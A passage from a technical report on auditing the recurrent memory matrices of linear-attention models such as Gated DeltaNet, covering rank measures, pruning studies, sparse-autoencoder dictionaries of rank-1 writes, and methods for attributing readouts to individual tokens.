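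Decay makes the strengths of otherwise equal items differ only slightly. With a gate of 0.99, two successive items of equal length have strengths of 1 and 0.99. In coordinates where their keys and values are the axes, adding 0.005 to each of the two off-diagonal entries turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. Random keys in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so in practice the singular vectors thoroughly mix items of similar strength.

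A single item much stronger than the rest is easier to find. If the first value in the additive example were ten times as long, the first right singular vector would be within 0.3 degrees of $k_1$ and the first left singular vector within 3.5 degrees of $v_1$. But the second right singular vector would still be 37 degrees from $k_2$, since it has to be orthogonal to the first. Components in a learned dictionary of writes don't have to be orthogonal, so they avoid this distortion.

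The decay-corrected difference between two consecutive snapshots has only one singular pair, the directions of the last key and its pseudo-value.

### Ways of counting directions

Singular values are more dependable than singular vectors, and they stay the same when the keys are rotated. Researchers mainly use them to measure how many directions a matrix has in use. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, but rounding errors make nearly all of them slightly positive, so people use one of several substitutes.

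Nazari and Rusch use the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which equals 1 when one direction contains everything and 128 when 128 directions are equally strong. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, use a threshold rank, the number of singular values larger than $10^{-4}$ times the largest. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, count how many of the largest singular values account for 95% of the sum of squares. Papers often call each of these the "effective rank", although they can differ enormously for the same matrix.

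| Singular values | Stable rank | Threshold rank | Number for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive example: 1.265, 0.632 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Delta-rule example: 1, 0.8 | 1.64 | 2 | 2 |
| One of 1, 127 of 0.1 | 2.27 | 128 | 117 |
| One of 1, 127 of 0.00001 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 equal values | 128 | 128 | 122 |

The third row matters most because its matrix is nearly one-dimensional by stable rank but full by threshold rank. Stable rank measures how far the first direction dominates, whereas threshold rank counts every direction above a small cutoff. A direction at that cutoff has only a hundred-millionth of the squared size of the largest, so rounding can strongly affect the threshold rank. An auditor who saves the matrices in a 16-bit format may count directions that exist only because of rounding.

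### Two groups of heads in Qwen3-Next

Sun and colleagues tracked the threshold rank of heads in Qwen3-Next as the model processed text. Each write adds at most one to the exact rank, so after t tokens the rank of a 128-by-128 matrix is at most the smaller of t and 128. In some heads, the threshold rank rose close to this limit and stayed there, while in others it stayed near zero. The two groups were about equally large, and their positions across the layers looked random.

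A head's group barely changed as the text went on. Sun and colleagues ranked each layer's heads by threshold rank at two widely separated points, such as tokens 128 and 2,048, and the correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.90 in most layers. The heads' nuclear norms (sums of singular values) at the two points also had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in most cases. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because lists of positive numbers tend to have fairly high cosine similarity. Two unrelated lists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 on average.

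Their mathematical explanation for this stability relies on the false claim that once a head's rank fails to grow at one token, it never grows again. If an additive head writes the same pair twice and then a new one, for example, its rank goes from 1 to 1 to 2. The case for stable groups therefore rests on the measurements.

Each head's rank stayed high or low across Wikipedia text, computer code and mathematical papers. But when Sun and colleagues fed the model highly repetitive input, a loop of rare characters or common numbers, the ranks rose and fell with the loop and stayed well below the limit. A low rank in a head that normally has a high one therefore suggests repetitive input, although a very short text or a decay gate that has just cleared the matrix would also lower the rank.

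They removed each group in turn to find out which matters more, and tested two versions of the model on mathematics problems and on finding an item hidden in a long text.

| Model and task | All heads | Without high-rank heads | Without low-rank heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 25.0% |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 100.0% | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| Instruct, hidden item | 93.8% | 90.6% | 46.9% |
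| Thinking, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Thinking, GSM8K | 96.9% | 90.6% | 75.0% |
| Thinking, hidden item | 90.6% | 62.5% | 43.8% |

Removing the low-rank heads damaged reasoning far more in both models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant, and they propose a pruning method that reduces the memory for these matrices by 38.9%. The evidence for redundancy is weaker than the evidence that the low-rank heads matter. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests about 32 questions per task, so the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% may reflect a single question. In the Thinking model, removing the high-rank heads lowered the score on the hidden item by 28 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with redundancy.

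They suggest that high-rank heads store everything and fill up with noise, while low-rank heads keep a small, clean set of associations. If that is right, an auditor should query the low-rank heads first. But fast decay also produces a low rank. With equally strong writes at orthogonal keys and orthogonal values, a gate of 0.5 leaves only the latest 14 writes above the threshold, while a gate of 0.9 leaves 88. A fast-decaying head could be essential for following the last few words of a calculation but contain nothing from earlier in the text. The pruning results fit both explanations, so the auditor should check a low-rank head's decay gates before choosing it.

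### Low stable rank and the cost of removing channels

Nazari and Rusch divide the stable rank by the largest rank the matrix could have and call the result rank utilisation. In a DeltaNet model with 370 million parameters, rank utilisation averaged 0.053 over all heads and ranged from 0.01 to 0.16 in individual heads. For heads with 128 key columns, this corresponds to an average stable rank of about 7 and a range from about 1 to 20. The head whose full spectrum they plotted had a long tail of smaller singular values, so a low stable rank doesn't mean the other directions are empty.

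The right benchmark for these figures is the utilisation of a matrix with random content, which is 0.25 rather than 1. Thousands of additive writes with random keys and values produce a matrix whose largest singular value is about twice the root-mean-square of all its singular values, which gives a stable rank of about 32 and a utilisation of 0.25. The average DeltaNet head, at 5%, has about a fifth of that utilisation, which is low but less extreme than a comparison with 1 suggests.

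Nazari and Rusch removed half the key channels from this model, choosing them so that the remaining keys and queries were as close to independent as possible. Without retraining, the model's perplexity rose only from 29.8 to 31.4. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet, halving the channels and briefly retraining the model lowered its average score on general language tasks from 59.4% to 58.0%. Removing a random half gave 57.8%, so the choice of channels made little difference on these tasks.

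Retrieval suffered much more. The halved Gated DeltaNet found a hidden item in 4,000 tokens 61.9% of the time, down from 81.3%. A hybrid model, Qwen3.5 9B, stayed at 100% after the same reduction, probably because its attention layers could still look the item up. Channels that aren't needed to predict ordinary text may therefore still contain the specific associations that an auditor is looking for.

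Wan and colleagues found an even larger gap in a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet with 192 heads, each holding a 256-by-256 matrix. In most heads, far fewer than 256 singular values accounted for 95% of the matrix's squared size, and the number varied widely. Yet when they removed three quarters of the key channels without retraining, accuracy on a four-choice recall test fell from 70.5% to 33.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

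Projecting the keys onto their principal components instead, with more dimensions for some heads than for others, kept accuracy at 60.4% for the same amount of memory. Wan and colleagues also tried building the projections from the memory matrices or from the values, but keys worked best. They had to fix each projection in advance from sample texts, so this doesn't test the singular vectors of a particular snapshot. It does fit their argument that a matrix's main directions also depend on values, gates and the order of writes, and need not match those of the keys.

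### Rank is not a count of facts

The exact rank is at most the number of writes. This is the only firm relation between the two, and it is almost uninformative for a text of several thousand tokens. The number of retrievable items can be well above or well below the rank.

The number of stored items can exceed the matrix's rank because retrieval doesn't require a separate direction for each item. Under the random model for additive writes, a 128-by-128 head has rank at most 128, but it can hold about 840 items and still let an auditor pick each one's value from a large bank. If a head writes the same value at a hundred different keys, the rank is 1, because the sum of the writes is the outer product of that value and the sum of the keys.

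A matrix can also hold far fewer facts than its rank. A text of 128 filler words with independent keys and values fills every direction, and a single fact may take several writes because the model spreads it over several tokens.

Another problem with stable rank is that it can fall as items accumulate. In the earlier estimate for SiLU, unrelated keys had an average overlap of 0.12. If values have the same bias, each additive write contributes a little to one shared direction, and this shared part builds up while the rest partly cancels. After a thousand unrelated writes, the stable rank is then only about 1.1, even though the threshold rank is 128. The delta rule's correction should limit this build-up.

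The measurements by Sun and colleagues, Nazari and Rusch, and Wan and colleagues show how the squared size of the matrix spreads over directions. A strong direction may come from one item, many similar items or a shared bias, so none of these measurements establishes how many facts a trained head stores.

### Which readouts are fragile

The singular values also show how much a small error in a candidate key would change the readout. Let q be the probe and ε the error in it. The ratio of the relative error in the readout to the relative error in the probe is

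$$R=\frac{\|S\varepsilon\|/\|Sq\|}{\|\varepsilon\|/\|q\|}$$

For a given probe, the worst error points along the first right singular vector, and the ratio is then

$$R_{\max}=\frac{\sigma_1\,\|q\|}{\|Sq\|}$$

The auditor can calculate this ratio for every readout from only the largest singular value and the lengths of the probe and the readout. If the probe is also the worst possible, the ratio equals the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Nazari and Rusch prove that, for a matrix of full column rank, this worst-case ratio is at least one divided by the square root of the rank utilisation. It is therefore at least 4.3 at their average utilisation of 0.053, and at least 10 at a utilisation of 0.01.

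The bound does not guarantee that high utilisation keeps errors small. A matrix with 127 singular values of 1 and one of 0.001 has a utilisation of 0.99, yet the relative error can grow a thousandfold when the probe lies along the weakest direction. The bound also assumes that the worst probe and the worst error occur together. For random error directions, the root-mean-square growth in relative error is $\|S\|_F\|q\|/(\sqrt{d_k}\,\|Sq\|)$, where $\|S\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

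For the matrix with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.1, R depends heavily on the probe. It is at most 1 and typically 0.13 for a probe along the strong direction, but it can reach 10 and is typically 1.3 along a weak direction. A candidate with a cosine of 0.96 to the true key has a relative error of about 0.28, so along a weak direction the readout would typically be off by 37% of its length, and at worst by 280%.

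In the additive example, $R_{\max}$ is 1.08 for a direct readout at either key. The near-miss key (0.8, 0.6) falls below this maximum, since its 28% error changes the readout by 17%. For the joint readout, the unbinding vectors have length 1.25 and $R_{\max}$ rises to 1.58. Removing interference thus makes the readout more sensitive to probe errors, and the auditor can use $R_{\max}$ to see by how much.

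### When one direction dominates

A robust readout can still be uninformative if one direction dominates the matrix, because most probes then return roughly the same vector, $\ell_1$, whether or not the model stored anything under them. For random probes, the share of the total squared readout that lies along $\ell_1$ is one divided by the stable rank, which is about 15% at a stable rank of 7, 44% at 2.27, and more than 90% at 1.1.

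One remedy is to subtract the first component from the matrix and repeat the search. In the additive example, this component contains 80% of the squared size, but on its own it returns (0.8, 0.8) at both keys, so it can't distinguish the two items. After it is subtracted, the readouts are (0.2, −0.2) at $k_1$ and (−0.2, 0.2) at $k_2$. The weaker component therefore contains all the difference between the items, and an auditor who treated small singular values as noise would discard it.

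Before subtracting anything, the auditor should compare the first singular vectors with those from the same head on unrelated texts. If they are nearly the same every time, they reflect a general bias and are safe to remove. If they are specific to this snapshot, they may come from an unusually strong item or a repeated phrase in the text.

In Gated DeltaNet-2, erasing can also enlarge part of the matrix. In *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) traced training failures in this design to its separate erase gates. The head reads the old content at the gated key $b_t\odot k_t$ but removes it along $k_t$, and amplification can occur when these two directions differ. With the second key of the running example, (0.6, 0.8), and erase gates of 1 and 0, one erasure can amplify a stored direction by up to 15%. Gated DeltaNet and KDA read and erase along the same key, so their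 erasures never amplify any part of the matrix.

In one failed run on texts of 64,000 tokens, the stable rank fell quickly to nearly 1 and stayed there until the numbers overflowed at token 52,736. The training loss showed little sign of the coming failure. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the text with all writes after the first 64 tokens switched off, the matrix kept growing, so new content couldn't have caused the growth. Three of eight pretraining runs failed, and one that finished normally had a matrix entry above $10^{36}$ at some point. If a Gated DeltaNet-2 snapshot has a stable rank near 1 and very large entries, the cause is therefore more likely to be runaway amplification than one important fact.

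### Choosing which heads to query

Calculating the singular values of all 2,304 matrices in a model like Qwen3.8-27B takes much less time than querying each matrix with thousands of keys, so it makes sense to do it first. Wan and colleagues found some evidence that the spectra are a useful guide. When they used singular values to decide how many dimensions each head should keep, recall was 14 to 23 percentage points higher than when every head kept the same number.

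Heads appear to keep their rank from text to text, so the auditor can use other snapshots to choose heads before looking at the snapshot under examination. The most promising heads have slow decay and no single dominant direction. Only planted test items can show whether such a head returns the right values. The auditor should also plant a few in heads with less promising spectra, because the link between rank and readable content is still largely untested.

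## Decomposing the matrix with a learned dictionary of writes

The SVD splits one matrix at a time into orthogonal components, but a model's writes are rarely orthogonal. Another approach is to collect many matrices from the same head and learn a dictionary of building blocks, so that any of the matrices can be rebuilt from a few blocks. If the model writes similar things in many texts, those recurring writes would make efficient building blocks, and an auditor without candidate keys could look for them in a snapshot.

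### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for learning such a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the internal vectors of a larger model. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron may respond to academic citations, web requests and Korean text, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

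An SAE converts a vector x into a list of activations h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e),\qquad \hat x = W_d h + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry, or atom, so $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of atoms plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \gamma\sum_i h_i$$

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes activations toward zero. Without it, the network could use every atom at once, and training would not push it to separate concepts. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, so a popular variant, TopK, drops it and keeps only the K largest activations for each input.

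Sparsity could help with the ambiguity that makes singular vectors unreliable. When many snapshots contain the same stored pair, each time alongside different pairs, the singular vectors mix it with the others in each matrix. A single atom equal to the pair's outer product could represent it in every snapshot. This only works for pairs that recur, so a name and a phone number that occur together in a single document would never get their own atom.

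### Atoms in the shape of a write

The simplest SAE for a 128-by-128 matrix treats its 16,384 entries as one long vector. Each atom of this "flat" SAE can be any matrix at all, so one atom may combine many writes. But apart from decay, a Gated DeltaNet head changes its matrix by one outer product per token. Young therefore restricts each atom to rank 1:

$$\hat S = \sum_i h_i\,\hat v_i\hat k_i^\top$$

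Here $\hat v_i$ is the atom's value side and $\hat k_i$ is its key side, both unit vectors. Each atom needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

The encoder can have a matching form, $h_i=\hat v_i^\top S\,\hat k_i$, before the sparsity step. This is a direct readout at the atom's key side, scored by its inner product with the value side. (Young's version gives the encoder its own pair of vectors, which training may move away from the decoder's.)

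With the two true writes of the running example as atoms, the additive matrix has activations of 1 and 1, and the dictionary reconstructs it exactly. The delta-rule matrix has activations of 0.64 and 1, and its reconstruction misses the −0.48 in the top row. A dictionary trained on matrices like this one would do better to replace the first atom with one that pairs the value (1, 0) with the key (0.8, −0.6). At an activation of 0.8, that atom makes the reconstruction exact, but no write used that key. The atom represents what remained of the first item after the second write. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a delta-rule memory well even when its atoms aren't writes.

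### Training WriteSAE

Young trained a separate dictionary for each head he examined in Qwen3.5-0.8B, using about five million saved matrices per head and holding out a fifth of them for validation. The loss is the average squared difference between the entries of S and $\hat S$, plus a small term that trains long-inactive atoms to rebuild what the others missed. He also reset atoms that remained inactive. The main dictionary, for head 4 of layer 9, has 2,048 atoms and uses 32 per matrix on average. Although the method is called WriteSAE, its loss is computed only from states, not from individual writes.

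Restricting the atoms to rank 1 raised the reconstruction error, relative to a flat dictionary, by 4% in layer 9, 8% in layer 1 and 75% in layer 17. The matrices in layers 1 and 9 have one direction far stronger than the rest, whereas those in layer 17 spread their content more widely. Rank-1 atoms thus do worst in the kind of matrix where an auditor would hope to find many separate items.

Of the 2,048 atoms, only 316 stayed active. Ordinary SAEs can lose far fewer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, reports a negligible number of dead atoms in almost all of its dictionaries. But those SAEs are trained on the vector passed between layers, so their atoms are vectors and can't replace a matrix write. Young also kept nearly all the atoms alive with learned activation thresholds, but that dictionary used about 1,142 atoms per matrix, far too many for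 a readable inventory. The number of live atoms also isn't fixed by the head, since another run in Young's sweep, also with 32 atoms per matrix, kept only 173.

Young then compared each live atom with the model's actual writes at the positions where the atom was active. Using a median cosine of 0.05 as the threshold, he classed 222 atoms as "registers", which resemble single writes, and 94 as "bundles", which don't. This is a low threshold but well above chance, since two random outer products of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.008.

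### The replacement test

Young tested whether an atom can do the job of the write it replaces. At each position where the dictionary was active, he

1. took the atom with the largest activation and made separate copies of the model's cache;
2. removed the current token's write from the head's matrix;
3. put the atom in its place in one copy, a random outer product of the same size in another, and nothing in a third;
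4. continued the forward pass and compared each final token distribution with the unmodified model's.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The atom does better than deletion if it gives a lower divergence.

Across layers 1, 9 and 17 of the 0.8B model, the atom won at 4,481 of 4,851 positions, or 92.4%. In layer 9 alone it won at 91.25% of 1,851 positions, which implies about 93.1% for the other two layers combined. But those layer 9 positions involved only eight atoms, mostly registers. A wider test of 87 atoms in the same head averaged 89.8% per atom (95% interval 88.1% to 91.3%), which is the better estimate for an atom chosen without inspection. The head was typical of layer 9, where the 15 heads with active atoms averaged 89.3% and the lowest was 82.6%.

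Random outer products did much worse than deletion, so the direction of the atom matters. In Mamba-2, where Young changed the atoms to match that model's writes, the atom did better at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. The median divergence was 0.97 with the atom inserted, 1.62 with deletion, and 2.32 with a random atom.

Two details of the set-up affect what a win means. Young describes the inserted atom in some places as scaled by its activation and in others as scaled to the size of the model's write, so a replication should check the code. He also defines the write as the outer product of the token's key and value. But a delta-rule head adds the pseudo-value instead, as in the equation in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, so his definition leaves out what the token erases. Removing Young's write from the second step of the running example leaves

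$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The second token has still erased part of the first item. Removing its whole effect would have restored the first item in full.

### Successful replacements that don't resemble the write

The median cosine between the register atoms and the real writes was 0.262 in the main head. The cosine between two outer products is the product of their key-side and value-side cosines, so if both sides match equally well, each has a cosine of about 0.51, or an angle of 59 degrees. An auditor who treated such an atom's key side as the stored key would probe in largely the wrong direction. The best atom had a cosine of 0.985, but it was active at only about one token in 2,000.

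Even at the best possible scale, an atom with a cosine of 0.262 to the write accounts for 7% of the write's squared size. If the atom is the same size as the write, it is farther from the write, entry by entry, than a matrix of zeros. The atoms must therefore perform better because they affect the model's prediction in a similar way, not because they copy the write.

The wider test supports this reading. Even atoms whose median cosine with the real writes was negative beat deletion at 91.5% of positions. Registers beat deletion 91.4% of the time and bundles 89.0%, a difference well within what chance would produce. An auditor therefore can't cite a successful replacement as evidence that an atom identifies the stored content.

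A simpler baseline did about as well in this head. Young trained a flat SAE on the same matrices, took the strongest singular component of its reconstruction, scaled it to the size of the model's write and inserted it. This component won at 91.36% of 1,851 positions, against 91.25% for the rank-1 atoms, a difference of about two positions. Young's explanation is that one direction dominates the head's state, so both methods find it. If so, the test mainly shows that the dominant direction is a decent substitute for a typical write in this head, which is useful to know but isn't an item an auditor could put in a report.

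### Heads where replacement fails

Similarity to real writes doesn't predict success across models either. The last column gives the flat baseline's win rate where Young reports one.

| Model and layer | Median cosine of register atoms | Rank-1 or matched atom | Flat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.262 | 91.25% | 91.36% |
| Mamba-2 370M, layer 24 | 0.058 | 82.85% | 76.30% |
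| RWKV-7 1.5B, layer 12 | 0.180 | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 0.152 | 48% | – |
| DeltaNet 1.3B, layer 12 | 0.997 | 48.3% | – |

The Mamba-2 figure comes from a smaller comparison than the 88.1% above. Mamba-2 is the only case in the table where atoms shaped like the model's writes clearly beat the flat dictionary.

DeltaNet's six register atoms match the writes almost perfectly, but replacement does no better than chance. This head has no decay, and a single direction holds 97.8% of the squared size of its matrix. Young found that the atom follows the average direction of all the writes, so an auditor can't use its cosine of 0.997 with nearly every write to tell them apart. Deleting a write also hardly changed the output (the median divergence was 0.00023), which left very little effect for the test to measure.

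The failure in the 4B model is more worrying because the architecture is the same as in the main experiment. At layer 12, atoms beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, even though the reconstruction error was 0.0000056, lower than the 0.000022 in the 0.8B head. Young concludes that in larger models, reconstructing states accurately does not ensure that atoms match writes, and proposes a loss that directly rewards matching writes.

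The proposal is sensible, but the comparison of errors is weak evidence for it. Raw squared error depends on the magnitude of the matrix's entries, and head 4 had the highest error of the heads Young lists for layer 9, about 40 times the lowest. The 4B figure is close to the average for that layer, so it may not reflect better reconstruction.

An auditor should run the replacement test on each head before using its dictionary, even if the reconstruction error is low. Young claims in an appendix that the success rate is above 89% at every Qwen size, but the 4B result contradicts this and the table cited there contains no replacement rates. The register atoms also match real writes less closely in larger models, with a median cosine of 0.085 in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

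### Predicting the effect on a token

Young also derives a formula for how an inserted atom changes the model's score for a token, its logit. If z is the amount inserted and e is the token's output embedding, mapped back into the head's value space, then

$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; z\,G\,(\hat k_i^\top q_t)\,(\hat v_i^\top e)$$

The first bracket measures how well the later query matches the atom's key side, and the second measures how strongly the value side favours the token. G covers everything else, mainly the product of the decay gates since the insertion.

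In the main head, the formula fits measured changes with a median R² of 0.98. But Young fitted G to the measured changes, so this supports the form of the formula more than its power to predict. When he used the formula to choose directions for new writes, it predicted the sign of the change correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16.

The fit also holds only for the tokens the perturbation affects most. By the fiftieth token, R² falls to about 0.05, so the formula helps little with a rare name that the atom affects only slightly. On Mamba-2 and at the failed layer of the 4B model, R² is slightly negative, meaning the formula does worse than always predicting the average.

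The derivation assumes that later keys barely overlap the atom's key side. In the running example with a gate of 0.9, suppose the atom is the first write and the query is the second key. Multiplying decay by query match gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the first value. The true amount is zero because the second write removed everything the first had stored along that key. An auditor therefore has reason to distrust the formula wherever a text corrects or replaces earlier content.

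Choosing a direction with the formula and writing it at three consecutive positions made tokens initially ranked between 100 and 1,000 appear in every continuation, up from a third of them. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

### Different atoms from different training runs

When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The new atoms still split into registers and bundles, with about as many in each class as before.

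Ordinary SAEs have this problem too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms in a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B. But it counted a match at a cosine of 0.7, and Young's threshold of 0.9 is much stricter. If he compared whole atoms, both sides have to match at about 0.95. Most of his atoms were also dead, and there is no reason to expect dead atoms to recur. Even so, if the 1% refers to all 2,048 atoms, no more than 20 recurred, a small fraction of the 316 live ones.

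An atom that fails to recur may not be noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. The atoms that almost never reappeared still lay in a subspace that did, and each run divided that subspace into different atoms. Those unstable atoms mattered little for reconstruction, whereas nearly all of Young's atoms are unstable, including those that pass the replacement test. If memory dictionaries behave the same way, two auditors could agree that a snapshot has content in a certain subspace but list different atoms for it. A label such as "atom 412" is meaningful only with the saved dictionary it came from, and a finding should be reproduced in a retrained dictionary before anyone relies on it.

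### Searching without candidate keys

A dictionary is still useful when the auditor doesn't know what the text was about. Its atoms come from the same head as the snapshot, so they are already in the right coordinates. The auditor computes the activations and looks up the training passages where the strongest atoms were active to make a first guess at the kind of material the head has stored. The key sides can then serve as extra probes in a direct readout. Young's derivation updates the matrix with keys along the rows but reads it as if they were along the columns, so the auditor should use a known write to check which side of a released atom is the key.

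The guesses are broad. Young describes three of his example atoms as responding to proper nouns, to delimiters and to spans of factual text. From the first description, a reader might infer that the head stored a name, but not which name. Naming an atom after the token it promotes can be even less informative. For atom 412 that token is "space", which the model ranked around 68,000th at the positions where the atom was active.

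A strong activation also doesn't prove that the memory contains anything like the atom. A TopK dictionary selects a fixed number of atoms for any matrix, even if none of them match, and the activations contain the same interference as other direct readouts. After 1,000 additive writes with random unit keys and values and no decay, an atom unrelated to any of them would typically have an activation of about 0.25, positive or negative, compared with about 1 for an exact match. The highest of 2,048 unrelated atoms would reach about 0.85. The auditor therefore needs to compare the activations with a baseline from the same atoms on unrelated snapshots.

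Even a genuine match doesn't show which token produced the write. The median register in the main head was active at 100 of 10,000 validation tokens, so a register's presence in a snapshot could come from any of many positions, or from several at once. A strong write from long ago and a weak recent one can also give the same activation. The replacement test doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it covers a write at the moment the model makes it, not what remains hundreds of tokens later. The decomposition also uses only about 32 atoms to describe a matrix that has received up to 1,024 writes, so most writes can't have their own atom.

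### Methods that aim at tokens directly

Two methods for Mamba, a related architecture, do not use a learned dictionary. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses small models trained to memorise key-value pairs. Their states look like noise, but projecting both sides of a state onto the vocabulary gives a token-by-token table in which the stored pairs are visible. The analysis also shows that the convolution shifts each key by one position, so a value is stored under the token before it. When the projection works, an auditor can identify the tokens in each pair without training anything. But the models learned an artificial task in which tokens are the only content, and in the upper layers of a large language model, keys and values may not correspond to single tokens.

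*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains a second copy of Mamba to regenerate the input text from the first copy's saved state, including the convolution buffer. Comparing the output with the original shows which kinds of words the state loses. An auditor can read the output directly, but the decoder is itself a language model and can fill gaps with plausible words, so the text may contain details that the state never held.

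Young's code and trained dictionaries are public, and one main configuration takes about six hours on a single H100 processor, so others can repeat his tests without much computing time. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) later applied deletion on a larger scale, erasing one of two whole memory blocks after a model had stored a set of associations. Erasing the first block reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to between 0.02% and 3.4% across three training runs, where guessing would give 3.1%, while erasing the second left it above 99%. The associations clearly depended on the first block, yet linear probes trained on 24,576 examples could not recover the stored value vectors from any of the raw readouts with a cosine above 0.9.

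## Tracing stored content to the tokens that wrote it

With a log of the keys, values, write strengths and decay gates, an auditor can split a delta-rule matrix exactly into one part per token. The two ways to do this can attribute the same readout to different tokens.

### Splitting by writes

Each Gated DeltaNet update decays the old matrix and adds one outer product, $S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+u_tk_t^\top$, where $u_t=\beta_t(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t)$ is the pseudo-value. Repeating this from an empty matrix up to token T gives

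$$S_T=\sum_i A_i\,u_i\,k_i^\top$$

where $A_i$ is again the product of the decay gates after token i. Yang and colleagues use this form, without decay, to train DeltaNet. It has the same shape as an additive memory, so they can compute the pseudo-values of a whole block of tokens without building the matrices in between.

In the running example, the pseudo-values are (1, 0) for the first token and (−0.6, 1) for the second. Reading at $k_1$ multiplies them by the key overlaps, 1 and 0.6:

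$$1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+0.6\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's value appears at full weight, and the second token's part contains the −0.36 that cancels some of it.

### Splitting by values

The other form of the update multiplies the old matrix by $M_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$ and then adds $\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$. Repeating that gives

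$$S_T=\sum_i\beta_i\,v_i\,\tilde k_i^\top,\qquad \tilde k_i=M_TM_{T-1}\cdots M_{i+1}k_i$$

This sum contains the original values, and the effect of every later write is in the altered keys $\tilde k_i$, which Park and colleagues call time-evolved keys. In the example, the second write changes the first key to $k_1-0.6\,k_2$, or (0.64, −0.48). Its inner product with $k_1$ is 0.64, so the readout is

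$$0.64\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+0.6\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The total is the same, but the first token's weight is now 0.64 instead of 1.

An auditor can compute these weights without forming any matrix by updating one vector, p, while reading the log backward. The vector starts as the probe. At each token, from the last to the first, the auditor records the weight $\beta_i\,k_i^\top p$, then replaces p with $\alpha_i\,(p-\beta_i\,k_i\,k_i^\top p)$. For the probe $k_1$, the second token's weight is 0.6, p becomes (0.64, −0.48), and the first token's weight is 0.64.

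The weights for every query in a text form a table much like a standard transformer's attention pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that this table could interest interpretability researchers, although they avoid computing it in training because of the computation it requires. Unlike softmax weights, the entries can be negative. Reading the example at (0, 1) gives the first token a weight of −0.48.

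### Which split to use

Auditors usually want to know which tokens' content is in a readout, and they can find this by splitting the readout by values. With the keys and gates fixed, the matrix is linear in the values, so setting the first value, which has a weight of 0.64, to zero would remove exactly 0.64 times that value from the readout.

The split by writes shows what each update added to the matrix. It is the right tool for finding when the contents changed, but it can be badly misleading about what they are now. Suppose a head writes "three o'clock" and later "four o'clock" at the same unit key, both at full strength. Only the second value remains. The split by writes still assigns the first token its whole value, and assigns the second token the second value minus the first. The split by values gives the first token a weight of zero.

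Neither split always gives the effect of skipping a write, where the gates still decay the matrix but the head adds nothing at that token. Skipping the write at token $i$ removes $u_i\tilde k_i^\top$, which combines the pseudo-value from one split with the altered key from the other. The table shows all three calculations for the readout at $k_1$.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
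| Split by writes | (1, 0) | (−0.36, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| Split by values | (0.64, 0) | (0, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| Effect of skipping the write | (0.64, 0) | (−0.36, 0.6) | (0.28, 0.6) |

The effects of skipping each token don't add up to the readout because the second write depends on the first. Without the first token, the second would have had nothing to remove. An auditor who reports a token's "contribution" to a readout should therefore say which calculation they used.

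### Recovering the original values

Both splits use logged or recomputed values. An auditor whose log contains only keys and gates, or who wants to check the logged values against the matrix, has to read the values from the matrix.

The first step is the joint readout, $SKG^{-1}$, which on a delta-rule matrix returns the decayed pseudo-values $w_i=A_iu_i$. In the example, the direct readouts are (0.64, 0.6) and (0, 1), and multiplying by the inverse Gram matrix gives

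$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 1). Searching a value bank with the second column could easily give a wrong result, since no token had that value.

Each pseudo-value depends only on its own value and on earlier writes, so the auditor can undo the corrections in order, starting with the first token:

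$$v_t=\frac{1}{A_t}\left(\frac{w_t}{\beta_t}+\sum_{i<t}(k_i^\top k_t)\,w_i\right)$$

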